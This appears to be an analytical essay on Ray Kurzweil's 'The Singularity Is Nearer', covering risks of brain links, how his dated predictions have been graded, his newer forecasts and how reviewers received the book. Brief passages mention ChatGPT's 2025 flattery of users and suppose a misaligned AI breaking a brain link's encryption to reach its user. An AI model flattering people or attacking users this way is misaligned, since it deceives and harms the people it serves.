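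Bostrom also had practical doubts about brain–computer interfaces. He thought people could get most of the benefits from devices outside the body, without the risks of surgery. The eye already takes in information very quickly, so the bottleneck is the brain's ability to make sense of it. Removing that bottleneck would mean upgrading almost the entire brain, and Bostrom pointed out that a "whole brain prosthesis" is another name for artificial general intelligence. This fits Kurzweil's own forecast, in which artificial general intelligence arrives before the merger. Anyone able to build the part that makes a merged person superintelligent could also run it by itself.

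Decisions as ordinary as ordering dinner could move out of the biological brain. Matt Angle, the chief executive of the implant company Paradromics, told Forlini that future implants might detect what people want before they are aware of wanting it. If someone were hungry, the device would identify what they were hungry for and "deduce the next reasonable thing", which Forlini suggests could be an order on a delivery app. The person would probably like the dinner, but whoever wrote the software would have decided what counts as reasonable, and a restaurant chain might pay to influence that decision.

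### Who would run the cloud

The New Republic's reviewer complains that Kurzweil shows little suspicion of governments and companies, and little concern that the wealthy states and individuals who pay for this technology may want to entrench their own power. When the podcaster Joe Rogan pressed Kurzweil in 2024 about an AI-powered surveillance state, he talked about imperfections in the way phones are made.

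Kurzweil worries about power in the hands of small groups. He told la Repubblica that he is concerned about the spread of smaller language models built without adequate controls. He is much less worried about the large companies, and told The Guardian that all of them put more effort into safety than into new advances. PC Gamer's writer flatly disbelieved this, and Kurzweil offered no figures to support it. His trust in these companies is also in tension with his wish to distribute the powers of AI broadly, since a handful of them would be running most people's extra neurons.

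Those companies might be able to change how people think without their noticing. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 because they could compare the chatbot's opinions with their own. But if a company updated the software that does most of a person's thinking, that person would be using the updated software to judge the change.

The provider could also monitor users' thoughts. Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who has written a book on freedom of thought, tells Forlini that a person's thoughts and feelings are their "last space of true privacy." She warns that companies may learn what people want before those people know it themselves, and that employers could use two-way implants to nudge workers whose attention wanders.

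Outsiders might also break into a brain link. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers because an attacker within radio range could have changed their settings. A brain link would need far better protection, and AI is getting better at finding weaknesses. Sanders reports that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that researchers at each company had found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. American officials see no immediate and widespread threat to the public, and engineers can replace weak algorithms. But a misaligned AI that could break the encryption on a brain link could reach the user more directly than any AI can now.

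Torres argues that the technology elite will never let the masses join them in merging with AI. This is doubtful, because the same article reports that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, and companies that make money by signing up customers have little reason to turn them away. It is more likely that almost anyone could rent a connection from a small number of owners, who could then raise the price, change the terms or cut people off.

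Kurzweil answers worries about unequal access by pointing to mobile phones, which were expensive and worked badly at first, but which about three-quarters of the world's people now have. That took about forty years. If brain nanobots appeared in the late 2030s and spread at the same rate, they would reach three-quarters of humanity in the late 2070s. The delay did little harm with phones because having one early gave people hardly any power over others, but those who got a thousandfold increase in intelligence early might gain a great deal of power, perhaps enough to stop others from catching up.

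Some people will not want the connection. Kurzweil told la Repubblica that those who balk at the idea now are the same people who once thought they would never use a smartphone. Torres quotes a harsher remark of his, that people who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate", and interprets it as "Become posthuman or die out." It could also mean that people who refuse life-extending technology will die at the usual age. Either way, his argument that AI will be an extension of people does not help those who refuse. They would still live alongside far more intelligent minds, including those of enhanced neighbours, whose values they could not check.

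## How Kurzweil's predictions have been scored

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990, so his record is easier to check than most futurists'. The largest set is in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. By his own count, 86 percent of the predictions for 2009 came true or nearly did. Two groups of volunteers graded the same chapter and got 42 percent and 30 percent. The gap between these figures needs to be explained before the record can be used as evidence for his 2045 forecast.

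### What makes a prediction hard to score

Many of the predictions depend on words like "common", "routinely" and "most", which readers interpret differently. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, the prediction was false. But IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that if he only meant that small devices would replace bulky ones, his listeners may already have had the replacements in their pockets, since Treo and BlackBerry smartphones came out in 2002.

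Counts of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 differ. Kurzweil first counted 108 and later 147. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the chapter containing them into 172 statements. Dividing the text differently can change the score. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is wrong if counted as one prediction but half right if counted as two, because local roads did stay mostly conventional.

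Some predictions also depend on the same development. Kurzweil's list has separate entries for people mainly using portable computers, for those computers getting lighter and for most of them having no keyboard. The spread of laptops and smartphones decided all three, so getting them right is better evidence of one good insight than of three.

A forecaster can also score higher by predicting things that hardly anyone doubts. Dan Luu, who graded several well-known futurists in *Futurist predictions* (2022), gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mostly for betting against other people's rash claims. But it is hard to judge afterwards which predictions were easy. One of Armstrong's volunteers thought it had been obvious that China would be an economic power by 2009. Another reader replied that Japan had once looked just as unstoppable, until its growth collapsed.

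Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems by asking for probabilities. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The 1999 book states its predictions flatly, without probabilities. Suppose that Kurzweil was 90 percent sure of each one and that a share h of them came true. His score would be

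0.01h + 0.81(1 − h) = 0.81 − 0.8h

This is better than 0.25 only if h is above 70 percent. So Kurzweil does much better than someone who always says 50 percent if his own grades are right, and much worse if the volunteers' grades are right. The comparison puts bold forecasts at a disadvantage, since a detailed prediction can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. Armstrong thinks even 30 percent is much better than chance.

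### Kurzweil's own review

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded all 147 predictions and gave his reasons.

| Grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The 86 percent combines the first two rows. "Essentially correct" means Kurzweil expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two. He defends the category by saying the book made its predictions by decade, and his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. He also cites a film he was making at the time, in which an AI character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. On that timeline, Mitchell Kapor would win their bet, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would have been correct.

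That is a fair question about the Turing test, because Kapor's doubts go well beyond a delay of four years. It is less fair for a ten-year forecast about computers. Most people in 1999 already expected computers to get smaller and faster, so the date was a large part of what Kurzweil was predicting.

Kurzweil also complains that critics choose their examples selectively. One of them listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the rest. Grading the whole list avoids this problem, but Kurzweil graded his own predictions. In the section on computing, he rated 19 of the 26 predictions correct, 3 essentially correct, 4 partially correct and none wrong.

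### The volunteer assessments

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), posted on LessWrong, Armstrong says he started with ten randomly chosen predictions. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and could not classify the last. If 86 percent of the full list had been true by his standards, a random ten would include five or fewer true predictions only about once in 150 tries, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection.

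Armstrong then asked for volunteers. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. By his account, each received the 172 statements in a different random order and graded them on a five-point scale from true to false. He extended the predictions' deadline by two years, to the end of 2011. He told the volunteers to consider what a reader in 1999 would have understood, to give no benefit of the doubt when the wording was ambiguous, and not to mark a prediction down for being trivial.

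A second group graded the statements through Youtopia, a website that awards points for volunteer work, and its members could choose which ones to grade. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 assessors and Kurzweil's predictions for 2019.

| | 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 2009, Youtopia | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 172 | 171 | 105 |
| Individual grades | 531 | 204 | 3,078 |
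| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 65% |

Kurzweil's predictions were much less accurate over twenty years than over ten, and half of the grades for 2019 were a plain "false". The assessors were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they graded false. These concerned virtual reality or lifelike contact at a distance. For instance, Kurzweil had predicted that phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and that convincing artificial touch would be widely available.

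The prediction with the best grade was that a human underclass would still exist. The second best was more impressive. It said that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major political issue because databases would record almost every move a person made.

After the first round, Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment." He also gave Kurzweil credit for writing down predictions with dates attached at all, and suspected that most people's guesses in 1999 about 2019 would have been a lot worse.

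### Three predictions graded both ways

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer, and that the software would be far more accurate than human transcribers. In his review he admits that dictation doesn't account for most text, but still grades the prediction partially correct because dictation apps became popular on phones in December 2009. Armstrong, who graded ten of the predictions himself, marked this one false. People still typed, and an assessment by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that software was not close to outperforming human transcribers. Armstrong's grade is more accurate because both parts of the prediction failed.

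Kurzweil also predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marks this correct, citing evidence that includes iPods clipped to blouses and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Under Armstrong's rules, the standard is what a reader in 1999 would have imagined, and few readers would have taken "embedded in clothing" to mean "in a pocket". One commenter on the results called the prediction wrong but thought it harder to come up with than most. Smartwatches have since made the prediction partly true.

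The third prediction was that supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations per second) by 2009. IBM's Roadrunner could do a little over one. Kurzweil rated his prediction "essentially correct" because IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine, Sequoia, that would start work in 2012. It fails by Armstrong's rules, because his extended deadline was the end of 2011, when the world's fastest computer, Japan's K computer, reached about ten petaflops. Kurzweil has a better case here than with the jackets, because the number was clear and the industry reached it three years late, but the speed he predicted for 2009 was nearly twenty times Roadrunner's.

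Armstrong was sometimes the more lenient judge. Kurzweil gave himself only partial credit for predicting that people would talk to computers for routine business, and doubted that this would become ubiquitous in the next few years. Armstrong marked the prediction weakly true because Apple had built its assistant Siri into the iPhone by the end of 2011.

### Why the results differ so much

Near misses explain only a small part of the gap between the two scores. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, Kurzweil's own score is still 78 percent. If every "cannot decide" from Armstrong's volunteers counted as true, the volunteers' score would rise to 54 percent. The remaining 24 percentage points have to come from differences in how each side interpreted the words, divided up the text and understood the facts.

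Interpretation probably affects the scores most. Kurzweil often treats a product's existence as evidence that it is common. One LessWrong commenter observed that he seems to call anything on sale "common", whatever its price and however few people buy it. Predictions written in the present tense make this easier, because "people use wearable displays" could mean most people or a few soldiers.

The volunteers could be wrong too. Someone who doesn't follow technology closely may mark a prediction false because they don't know that the product exists. A reader who checked Armstrong's first ten grades admitted nearly making this mistake. The graders also knew whose predictions they were grading, and some may have wanted to see a famous optimist proved wrong.

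Another reader proposed a better test, in which some raters would judge the original prediction and others its opposite, such as "most portable computers will still have keyboards", without being told who the author was. If 60 percent accept the original and 70 percent accept the opposite, the total is 130 percent, and the 30 points above 100 measure how readily people agree with vague statements.

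Luu gave Kurzweil a far lower score, 7 percent, but he graded a different set of predictions, a Wikipedia list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in an article praising Kurzweil's accuracy. His figure therefore can't simply be averaged with the others. It is more useful for comparing Kurzweil with other futurists, since Luu also gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50 percent, which Luu attributes to Yegge's deep knowledge of his field. However, Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a decent record, which partly explains the contrast. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes a project that tried to avoid this bias by studying Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are not famous merely because their predictions came true.

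### Which kinds of prediction did well

A single accuracy percentage combines forecasts about laptops with forecasts about the economy and the human body. The table lists one success and one failure of each kind, all from the 1999 book.

| Kind | Came true, at least roughly | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations per second by 2009 | Carbon nanotubes are a standard material for computer circuits by 2019 |
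| AI | Neural networks are in wide use by 2019 | People dictate most text by 2009 |
| Medicine and disability | Blind people have pocket-sized reading machines by 2009 | Life expectancy is over 100 by 2019 |
| Social adoption | Privacy is still a major political issue in 2019 | Intelligent roads carry long-distance traffic by 2009 |
| Nanotechnology | Nanoengineering is not yet practical in 2009 | Someone has demonstrated autonomous machines built atom by atom by 2009 |

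Kurzweil's most accurate predictions have been about the price of computing and what software can do. One LessWrong commenter who had graded his earlier predictions thought his main mistake was to overestimate how much hardware and biology would change, and the table is consistent with that view.

His medical forecasts have been much too optimistic. American life expectancy was 78.8 years in 2019, more than twenty years short of his prediction. In nanotechnology, the only correct prediction in the table is that something would not have happened yet. Kurzweil gave himself partial credit for the atom-by-atom machines because researchers could place single atoms precisely and chips had tiny features, but neither is an autonomous machine. In 2010 he also wrote that the technology to build large objects molecule by molecule would arrive in the middle to late 2020s, but his 2024 book puts it in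 the 2030s.

Social forecasts can fail even when the technology works. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most business meetings to happen at a distance by 2019. The software existed, but people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic forced them apart the following year. He also predicted that better computers would have brought "continued economic expansion" by 2009, when the world was in its deepest recession since the 1930s. The New Atlantis quotes that prediction in its report on a Forbes review by Alex Knapp, which found most of the 2009 predictions wrong.

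The forecast of human-level AI by 2029 depends mainly on progress in computing and software, which Kurzweil has a good record of predicting. The merger forecast for 2045 also depends on nanobots, medical evidence that they are safe in the brain, and billions of people being willing to use them, and these are the areas where his predictions have done worst. A high overall score would therefore add little to the case for 2045, because much of it would come from forecasts about consumer electronics.

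Armstrong doubted that any consistent rule could correct for Kurzweil's optimism, and expected some predictions to be right, some early and some wrong. One reader of the 2019 results considered two rules, that Kurzweil's predictions come true ten years late or that they take twice as long as he says. The first would move the merger to 2055, and the second would move it to 2085, counting from 2005, when Kurzweil first gave the date. The same rules would move human-level AI to 2039 or 2059, and AI's progress makes both dates look too late.

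### The new book's other dates

*The Singularity Is Nearer* makes several forecasts that readers will be able to check long before 2045.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The most diligent people reach longevity escape velocity | About 2030 | No trial has shown that a treatment slows human ageing as a whole |
| People 3D-print clothes and other common goods | End of the 2020s | Companies print some shoes and most hearing-aid shells, but factories still sew nearly all clothes |
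| Developed countries have a universal basic income or something equivalent | Early 2030s | No developed country has a national one |
| Machines replace half of the work that technology can automate | 2030 | AI assists with a small share of work, with no large effect on employment |

Kurzweil's forecast about work comes from a 2023 report by the consultancy McKinsey, which estimated that existing technology could automate tasks taking up 60 to 70 percent of working time. The forecast that half of that work could be automated by 2030 is more cautious than it looks, because it covers only about a third of all work and assumes that businesses adopt the technology quickly. McKinsey's middle scenario was around 2045, but Kurzweil thinks further progress in AI will make the earlier date more likely.

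AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, according to *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That share would have to double about every two years to reach a third by the end of 2030. That growth is plausible, but assisting with a task is much easier than replacing the person who does it.

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The Marshall Islands began paying one to its residents in late 2025, but it is about $200 a quarter, and Kurzweil expects people to live well on theirs. Richer countries could afford such an income sooner if AI made their economies grow quickly, but parliaments would still have to vote for it. People could also disagree in 2033 about whether the prediction had come true, since a supporter might count a patchwork of existing benefits as "something equivalent".

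The forecast about 3D-printed clothing has the nearest deadline. Printers can already make wearable garments, so a generous grader could call the forecast correct today. If it means that ordinary people will print their own shirts, three years is very little time for printers to replace cheap cloth and sewing machines.

### Longevity and the year 2032

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Kurzweil has given several dates for it, and the first two in the table come from Luu.

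| Year of the forecast | Date given | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2011 | 10 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 |
| 2024 | About 2030, for the most diligent | 6 |
| 2026 | 2032 | 6 |

Luu complains that Kurzweil pushes the date back by more than a year every year. That was true between 2001 and 2016, when the date moved by 18 years, but it has moved only about three years since then.

In 2026, Kurzweil said that people would have beaten ageing by 2032. If he meant that the most diligent would reach escape velocity by then, he has delayed the book's date by about two years, and the goal is no closer than it was when the book came out two years earlier. If he meant that everyone would benefit by then, the new date is consistent with the book, which says the diligent will get there first. A small delay seems the likelier explanation, though the book's "about 2030" is vague enough for him to deny it.

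The trend offers little support for either date. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year. Luu found that it was actually rising by about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths in poorer countries. Kurzweil's claim is about the years a person has left, so life expectancy at older ages is a better guide. An American aged 65 could expect to live about 19.3 more years in 2014 and 19.7 in 2024. That is a gain of less than half a year in a decade, while escape velocity requires a gain of about a year every year.

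Kurzweil could reply that averages don't describe people who are diligent about their health, or that AI will find treatments unlike any we have now. The second reply is stronger, but new treatments would still have to go through the slow trials described earlier. A treatment that started a five-year trial today would not have results until the end of 2031.

The 2030 forecast that diligent people will reach longevity escape velocity would also be hard to check, because one healthy person's survival to 2032 wouldn't confirm it. Researchers could track the death rate of a large group instead. An adult's risk of dying normally doubles about every eight years, so if 60 out of 10,000 health-conscious people aged 60 died in one year, about 90 would be expected to die in a similar group aged 65. If the group had reached escape velocity, the number should stay close to 60 as it aged. Researchers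 would need several years of data to tell the difference, so even a correct forecast might not be confirmed until the mid-2030s.

### When forecasters expect too little

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated progress, so Kurzweil's record is a poor reason to discount every optimistic forecast about technology. When Todd compared predictions with eighteen months of progress, he found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

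The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and its AI agents had found the solution. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

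Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The median was also fairly close on most of the other tests, though it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. So forecasters were not always too cautious, but they badly underestimated AI progress in 2026.

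Todd's results help Kurzweil's case for human-level AI by 2029, a date that most forecasters once thought far too early. Dismissing that forecast because his predictions for 2019 were graded poorly would have been a serious mistake.

The results give much less support to Kurzweil's forecast of a merger. Todd compared forecasts of test scores, company revenue and the use of AI at work, none of which tracks progress in putting devices into the brain. He and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Even when AI improves faster than experts expect, the rest of the economy can take years to respond.

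## Whether reviewers thought the record justified the confidence

Reviewers of *The Singularity Is Nearer* often brought up Kurzweil's past predictions, but hardly any looked at how accurate they had been. The science writer Adam Becker came closest. In "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, he reports Kurzweil's own figure of 86 percent accuracy and says some independent estimates are much lower, but doesn't give them. Nearly everyone else relied on a few correct predictions they remembered, or on Kurzweil's reputation.

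Reviewers don't reliably remember even Kurzweil's most famous correct prediction. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Becker gives Kurzweil's deadline as 2000, while Daniel Smith, who reviewed the book on a Times of Israel blog before it came out, gives it as around 1998. According to The New Republic, Kurzweil predicted 1997 and the computer won in 1998. The prediction was good in every version, but a reader trying to learn how far off Kurzweil usually is would get three different answers.

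### Reviewers who let the record count

The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (2024), which gave the book a starred review, trusts the merger forecast more because the forecast of human-level AI looks good, although neither had come true in 2024. The reviewer says that human-level AI by 2029 was a bold prediction in 2005 but now seems "plausible, if not inevitable". The reviewer still finds the link between brain and cloud somewhat fanciful, but adds that Kurzweil's capacity for predictive thinking "should not be underestimated".

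Smith goes further, writing that Kurzweil's record shows "we can indeed predict the future". After describing the chess prediction and the 2015 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over a professional Go player, he asks why Kurzweil would back down now. He also quotes AI researcher Oren Etzioni's warning that people who extrapolate exponentials can be "exponentially wrong", but doesn't answer it.

The reviewer for Regulation, the Cato Institute's magazine, makes the more modest argument that people should consider what Kurzweil has to say. He admits that the merger "sounds wild" but points to Kurzweil's resume, which includes the National Medal of Technology and Innovation and 61 years of work on AI. That is reasonable, though Kurzweil's career in pattern recognition and synthesizers is more relevant to his forecasts about software than to those about robots in the bloodstream.

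The strongest statements come from the endorsements that Penguin Random House collected. The motivational speaker Tony Robbins recalls the 2029 forecast and says "here we are, right on track". The technologist Lloyd Watts writes that Kurzweil's predictions "have come true in spades". Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions, praises Kurzweil's accurate projections, and the inventor Dean Kamen calls his evidence indisputable. Other endorsers include Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and Martine Rothblatt, who founded the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. The historian Yuval Noah Harari says only that the book is fascinating and raises profound questions.

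Several of these people have ties to Kurzweil. Cerf and Kurzweil both work at Google, Diamandis founded Singularity University with him, and Robbins appeared in one of his films. Kurzweil has also sat on the board of Rothblatt's company since 2002. These people are not independent judges, though they may well be sincere. The back cover also carries Bill Gates's remark that Kurzweil is the best person he knows at predicting the future of AI. The remark doesn't cover nanobots, and Gates wrote it for the 2005 book, before anyone could check the predictions for 2009 or 2019.

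### Accepting the computing forecasts and doubting the rest

The New Republic's reviewer says that many of Kurzweil's long-range claims about computing power "have landed on dimes", but he has doubts about the material and political conditions that the remaining predictions depend on. He points out that a 1960s telephone contained about ten elements and a modern phone more than fifty, so computing has used a wider range of materials as it has improved. He also objects that Kurzweil treats the twenty years of disruption before the Singularity too lightly. For example, Kurzweil praises gig work for its flexibility and says that stagnant wage figures are misleading because they leave out the value people get from social media.

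Even this reviewer sometimes treats success in one field as evidence about another. He says that AlphaFold's progress in modelling biological molecules "chimes with" Kurzweil's forecast of longevity escape velocity this decade. AlphaFold is a very good reason to expect faster drug discovery, but it is weak evidence of how soon doctors will be able to slow ageing.

In The American Scholar, Sam Kean begins with Tomaso Poggio, a sceptic who expected AI to take far longer than it did to learn to describe images. Kean accepts that many of Kurzweil's predictions could come true "someday" but thinks the insistence on dates spoils an otherwise sharp book. His main reason is that physical processes don't speed up the way computing does. He also doubts that people will want everything Kurzweil offers. Kurzweil wonders whether anyone will still climb Mount Everest when virtual reality can take them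 there, and Kean replies that people climb it because it is dangerous and difficult.

Morgan (2025), in *The Singularity Is a Mirror*, divides Kurzweil's case into two claims. He calls the first, that computers keep getting faster and smarter, plainly true, and says there is no evidence for the second, that people and machines can merge. He objects on philosophical grounds that a machine handles information whereas a human mind grasps meaning, so no amount of computing could turn one into the other. If he is right, Kurzweil's forecasting record is irrelevant, because the merger is impossible. But Kurzweil's merger requires only that a brain use a machine for some of its thinking, not that a person become a machine, and Morgan accepts that people can use artificial limbs and glasses without ceasing to be human.

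In *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, Honigmann (2024) finds Kurzweil's "victory lap" over his past predictions the least interesting part of the book. He agrees that Kurzweil, once thought wildly optimistic, now looks conservative beside much of Silicon Valley. His doubts are about the technology's effects on society. He expects every technology in the book to create losers faster than it helps society as a whole, at least in the short term, and he sees no sign that political systems are getting exponentially better at dealing with this.

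### Why the record did not persuade the others

Nathaniel Rich reviewed the book for The New York Times under the headline *A.I. Will Fix the World. The Catch?* He lists several predictions that came true, including one from 2018 that a neural network would match doctors at analysing radiology images within two years. Researchers at Stanford achieved this two weeks later. Rich allows that the 2029 forecast may now seem conservative, but he objects to how Kurzweil handles risk. Kurzweil promises that life will change profoundly for the better if people can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges. Rich finds this condition very broad, writing that the "if" "contains libraries of unwritten ethics volumes" and Supreme Court opinions.

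The objection is a good one because Kurzweil's promise applies only if people meet the challenges. If they fail, the promise is never tested and he can't be wrong. Readers need to know how likely people are to succeed, and his correct predictions about chess and mobile phones don't help them estimate that.

Rich also quotes Kurzweil's assurance that "society will adapt" and presents it as Kurzweil's general view of risk. Rich thinks this kind of optimism turns into fatalism, presumably because nobody has to choose anything if adaptation is bound to happen. But Kurzweil also responds to risk by proposing rapid vaccine design, defensive nanobots and research on getting AI to report what it knows, all in a chapter that Rich never mentions.

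Becca Rothfeld's Washington Post review, *In The Singularity Is Nearer, Ray Kurzweil says we'll merge with AI* (2024), argues that Kurzweil's skill with computers has made him careless about everything else. She calls his account of why computing gets cheaper "sensible, even wise", but says he makes strident claims about identity, consciousness, medicine and history without seeing the limits of his own understanding. She accuses him of believing that any upward trend will continue. Her example is his claim that renewables' share of the world's electricity rose from 1.4 percent in 2000 to 12.85 percent in 2021 and that this progress "will continue exponentially".

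So far, her example supports Kurzweil. Those figures imply a doubling about every six and a half years, which would put the share at nearly 18 percent in 2024. Figures for that year from the energy think tank Ember, excluding hydroelectric power, give about the same share. But at that pace the share would pass 100 percent by about 2041, so growth has to slow well before then. Rothfeld is right about Kurzweil's general habit, and it matters more for her other example, his chart of the spread of democracy, because no technology drives that trend. She also notes that he treats a technology's adoption as inevitable once it exists, though many people tried the Metaverse and left.

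In his Nature review, Àlex Gómez-Marín summarizes the book's reasoning about danger as "what creates the problems will take care of them." On this reasoning, every harm becomes a reason to build more technology, so the benefits always outweigh the harms. He thinks this encourages people to adopt inventions first and agree on rules for them later. The replacement of the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer partly supports both men. Chemists found substitutes, but companies gave up the old refrigerants because governments agreed on a phase-out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Gómez-Marín overstates his case when he calls the analysis "invariably" positive, since Kurzweil accepts that people should give up some narrow lines of research.

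The science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil at a 2008 conference on the Singularity. In Horgan (2025), *The Singularity Cult*, a column on the movement as a whole, he recalls telling the audience that science had made little headway against cancer or schizophrenia and couldn't explain how brains make minds. ChatGPT has since surprised him, but he says there have still been no breakthroughs in cancer or mental illness. That is too strong for cancer. Most people with advanced melanoma used to die within about a year, but in a trial that reported ten-year results in 2024, 43 percent of those given two immunotherapy drugs were still alive. Still, these drugs came from decades of immunology and owed little to cheaper computing, so they support Horgan's broader point that medical progress doesn't follow the pace of computing.

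Two other reviewers were harsher about the evidence. Publishers Weekly (2024) complained that most of the arguments rest on Kurzweil's "unwavering confidence" in scientific progress. It cited his medical nanorobots, which he describes without giving much of the science needed to build them. The philosopher Anna Sarosiek writes that many of his predictions missed their dates and that the new book doesn't satisfactorily explain why. In a 2010 essay, Kurzweil explained the grades he gave his predictions for 2009. His predictions for 2019 needed an explanation more, because volunteers judged about two-thirds of them false.

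### Comparisons with religion

Reviewers who otherwise disagreed compared the book to a religious text. Kean remarks that Kurzweil capitalises "Singularity" like "the Rapture". Rothfeld finds some passages messianic, citing a promise that nanotechnology will let people grow working wings. The New Republic calls Kurzweil the leading spokesman for "AI messianism", and Sarosiek calls his forecast a "secular eschatology", meaning a doctrine of the end times without a god. Gómez-Marín hears in the title an echo of the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus announces that the kingdom of heaven has come near. He develops the comparison in his essay *The false religion of transhumanism*, where he accuses Silicon Valley of building a digital god. Even Smith, whose review is admiring, compares Kurzweil to John the Baptist.

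A forecast that resembles a prophecy can still be right. People have hoped to overcome disease for as long as there have been religions, and vaccines work. The resemblance is more useful for explaining why a forecaster might be overconfident. Kurzweil lost his father early and wants him back, and he has said that dying before 2029 would be a setback. Someone with that much at stake may have trouble noticing that the evidence has weakened.

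One test of Kurzweil's confidence is whether his dates respond to evidence. He has kept 2045 since 2005, which looks like faith, because computing has fallen well short of the projection he derived it from and several steps toward the merger have fallen behind schedule. But he has also kept 2029 since 1999, through years when most experts thought it absurd, and that persistence has served him well.

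### When one success supports another

A correct forecast is evidence about another forecast if the same skill or the same cause lies behind both. Suppose a reader gives even odds that Kurzweil has a sound way of predicting nanotechnology. Suppose also that someone with a sound way would get a typical computing forecast right 70 percent of the time, and someone without one would still manage 60 percent, because computing follows a well-known trend. Each computing hit then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.6. Five independent hits in a row would raise the reader's confidence from 50 percent to

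(0.7/0.6)⁵ ÷ [1 + (0.7/0.6)⁵] ≈ 68 percent

If a nanotechnology forecast came true 50 percent of the time for a sound forecaster and 10 percent for an unsound one, a single hit would raise the reader's confidence that Kurzweil is sound from 50 percent to 83 percent, a bigger increase than ten computing hits would produce. These figures are invented, but they show why Kirkus's inference from AI to brain implants is weak, since Kurzweil's record contains many hits in computing and almost none in nanotechnology.

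Kurzweil would say that the law of accelerating returns is the common cause, because it governs computing, and also biology and manufacturing once they become information technologies. His broadest evidence is a graph of milestones from the first living cells to the computer, with steadily shorter gaps between them. Becker argues that the graph shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. Events 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago will always be evenly spaced on such a scale, and people tend to list more events from recent times because they know more about them. Someone listing milestones in 1900 could have produced much the same line, ending in 1900. Without better evidence of a common law, the forecast for each field has to rest on that field's own record.

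Even within one field, a forecast about what a machine can do doesn't establish how people will use it. In radiology, Kurzweil was right that AI would soon match doctors at reading some images. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton went further and concluded that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

No record of this kind can support Kurzweil's confidence that people will manage the dangers. Someone who predicts every year that civilisation will survive is right every time until the year it doesn't, so a long run of correct predictions looks the same whether the risk is tiny or substantial.

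### How reviewers covered the dangers

Most reviewers gave the chapter on peril little space, and very few discussed misalignment.

| Reviewer | Coverage of the dangers | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute | All four dangers, with proposed defences | Explains both outer and inner misalignment |
| Nautilus | One sentence on AI, engineered viruses and nanobots | Names it |
| LessWrong | All four dangers | Names it and faults the book's treatment |
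| Morgan | A paragraph, mostly on gray goo | Mentions "value alignment" |
| Honigmann | All four dangers | Says AI could "run rogue" |
| Smith | Engineered weapons and Yudkowsky's warning of extinction | Doesn't explain it |
| Gómez-Marín | Names the threatening technologies | No |
| Rothfeld | One sentence on engineered diseases and nanobots | No |
| The New Republic | Passing references to extinction | No |
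| Rich, Kean, Kirkus | Nothing on the chapter | No |

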